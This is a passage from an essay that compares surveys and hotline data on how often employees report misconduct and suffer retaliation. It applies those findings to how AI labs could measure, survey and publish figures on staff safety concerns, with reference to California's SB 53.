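The surveys' wording explains some of the difference. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* says that Gallup's definition of unethical behaviour runs from disparaging a co-worker to securities fraud, and many people would not think a rude remark worth reporting. According to Jaeger, the 72% in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey includes people who reported outside the organisation. The claim that "most employees stay silent" holds in Gallup's survey but not in two of the others.

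The surveys agree more closely on how many employees say they would report misconduct. Ethisphere (2024), a firm that advises companies on ethics, found that 93% of employees said they would, but only 50% of those who witnessed misconduct did. Gallup's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* (Wetherell and Pendell) found a similar gap, with nine in ten saying they would report and four in ten doing so. An AI lab that asks its staff whether they would speak up should therefore expect reassuring answers that are of little use in predicting how many will.

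In the 2024 Gallup survey, 22% of those who had not reported said they stayed silent because they thought nobody would act, and 20% because they feared retaliation. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) found the two reasons tied at 34% each. Protecting people who report would not address the belief that nobody would act.

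Reporting rates in surveys are six to ten times those in hotline records. In Gallup's survey, 23% of employees knew of unethical behaviour and 43% of those reported it, or about 10 in every 100 employees. The Institute of Business Ethics' figures give 16 in every 100, while the median organisation in NAVEX's data logged 1.65 reports per 100 employees. The populations differ, and people may overstate how often they reported, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Half of those who reported in Gallup's survey went first to their manager, and many of those conversations presumably never entered a database. A lab that counted only hotline reports would miss most of the concerns its staff had raised, including most of those a manager could quietly ignore.

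Retaliation is even harder to measure. Of those who raised a concern in the Institute of Business Ethics' survey, 46% said they had suffered "personal disadvantage or retaliation". Personal disadvantage could include being dismissed, being snubbed, or missing a promotion for some other reason. Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported* gives a figure of 29% for the British part of the survey, which had 753 respondents. If a quarter of them knew of misconduct, as in the survey as a whole, the 29% is based on only about 120 people who raised a concern.

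Survey results can change over time because the survey itself has changed. Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put retaliation in the United States at 44% of those who reported, up from 22% in 2013. But the organisation revised its measures in 2017, according to its *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2021), so the revision may account for some of the increase. The survey also measures retaliation as employees perceive it.

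Company records show far less retaliation than employees report in surveys. Retaliation made up 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's 2025 data, and investigators substantiated 16% of those, the lowest rate for any type of report. That rate may be low because employees are often wrong about why a manager treated them badly, but also because the employer is investigating a claim against itself. Retaliation may also be underreported, since someone who has just suffered for one report has little reason to file another. The true rate of retaliation probably lies in the very wide range between what employees perceive and what employers admit.

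### Judging a wider duty to report

Child abuse laws offer a way to study duties to report, because American states require professionals such as teachers and doctors to report suspected abuse, and some states require every adult to do so. When a state widens the duty, the total number of reports is a poor measure of whether children are safer, and the number of confirmed cases is a better one.

Suppose a state receives 1,000 reports of child abuse a year and confirms 300. It then widens the duty to report, and reports double to 2,000. If it still confirms 300, the new law has produced only extra work. If it confirms 400, investigators have found 100 more abused children, even though the drop in the confirmed share from 30% to 20% looks like failure. They have also examined 900 more reports that they could not confirm, which places some burden on those families. If the extra work overwhelms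 investigators, confirmed cases could fall to 250 while abuse stays the same. A fair test would also compare the state with similar states that did not change their law, since confirmed cases may be rising everywhere.

In NAVEX's data on ordinary company hotlines, the median number of reports per 100 employees rose from 1.57 in 2024 to a record 1.65 in 2025, while the median share substantiated fell from 46% to 44%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.72 substantiated reports per 100 employees in 2024 and 0.73 in 2025. Multiplying medians is rough, but the result suggests that companies received more reports per employee and substantiated about as many as before.

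To tell whether compulsory reporting had worked, an AI lab would need to compare how many real faults staff reported before and after the change. It would therefore have to start counting before the duty took effect.

### Asking staff at AI companies

A useful survey would ask AI lab staff whether they know how to report a safety concern, trust the people who would receive it, and expect reporting it to harm them. General surveys offer some comparisons. For instance, 61% of the Institute of Business Ethics' respondents said their organisation had a confidential way to report.

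A lab surveying its staff would want to ask both whether they fear reporting misconduct and whether that fear would stop them. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 Americans. The firm's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that a third of workers "fear negative consequences" of reporting misconduct. Fair Play Talks describes the same finding as a third saying that such fear would stop them from reporting. These are different claims, because many people are afraid and report anyway.

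Recruitment can matter more than wording. AIWI's interviews with lab employees, for example, reached only people willing to talk to a whistleblower support group. To see how much this kind of self-selection can distort a result, imagine a lab with 3,000 employees, of whom 600, or 20%, fear retaliation:

| Who runs the survey | Fearful staff who answer | Other staff who answer | Share of answers that report fear |
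|---|---|---|---|
| A whistleblower group | 300 of 600 | 240 of 2,400 | 56% |
| The employer | 60 of 600 | 1,200 of 2,400 | 5% |

In the first survey, worried employees are eager to respond and most of their colleagues don't. In the second, worried employees stay away because they suspect the company can trace their answers. Both surveys collect hundreds of honest replies, but neither produces an estimate close to 20%. A larger sample would not help if the same kinds of people kept answering.

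An outside body could reduce the problem by inviting every employee to take a survey, keeping the answers from the employer, and publishing how many people it invited and how many replied. It would also have to combine the results of small teams so that managers could not guess who said what.

### Figures that labs could publish

According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy on raising concerns includes no performance indicators and no commitment to report on the system's activity to the board, staff or the public. OpenAI may track such figures privately, and at least some of the data should exist because SB 53 requires large developers to share certain reports and responses with their directors every quarter.

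Four figures would tell outsiders most about how a lab treats warnings, though a company could make any one of them look better than it should:

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, by type | Whether staff use the channel | Managers can keep concerns informal |
| Time from report to decision | Whether warnings get an answer while it still matters | Quick rejections shorten the average |
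| Share that led to a change | Whether reporting has any effect | The lab can count trivial changes |
| Retaliation complaints and their outcomes | Whether people suffer for reporting | Frightened staff don't complain |

Manipulating all the figures at once is much harder than manipulating one. A lab that rejected every report within a day would have an excellent response time but a very low share of reports that led to a change. The number of reports is the easiest figure to distort. Welch and Stubben write that some managers who dislike complaints have even changed the hotline's telephone number.

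Labs would need to separate misconduct reports from AI safety concerns, because otherwise three concerns about a model could go unnoticed among a hundred complaints about rudeness. They would also need different outcome categories for safety concerns, because "substantiated" doesn't fit a disagreement about acceptable risk. Better categories would be "changed the decision", "kept the decision and gave reasons" and "no decision yet". The last might be the most revealing, since a warning can remain in that category for months without anyone formally rejecting it. Soltes (2020) observed in *Paper Versus Practice* that little was known, beyond isolated examples, about how hotlines respond to actual allegations. Outsiders know even less about how AI labs respond.

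A small lab that receives three safety reports in a year may reasonably worry that publishing that figure would expose the people who made them. It could publish a combined figure for several years, or give its figures to an outside body that publishes totals for the industry.

From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a similar summary each year, anonymised and aggregated, of the reports that covered employees make to the office under SB 53. It will not include concerns that staff raised only inside their company, which is where most people start. If the first summary contains very few reports, that may be because labs dealt with the problems themselves, because staff did not know whether the law covered them, or because they were afraid to report.
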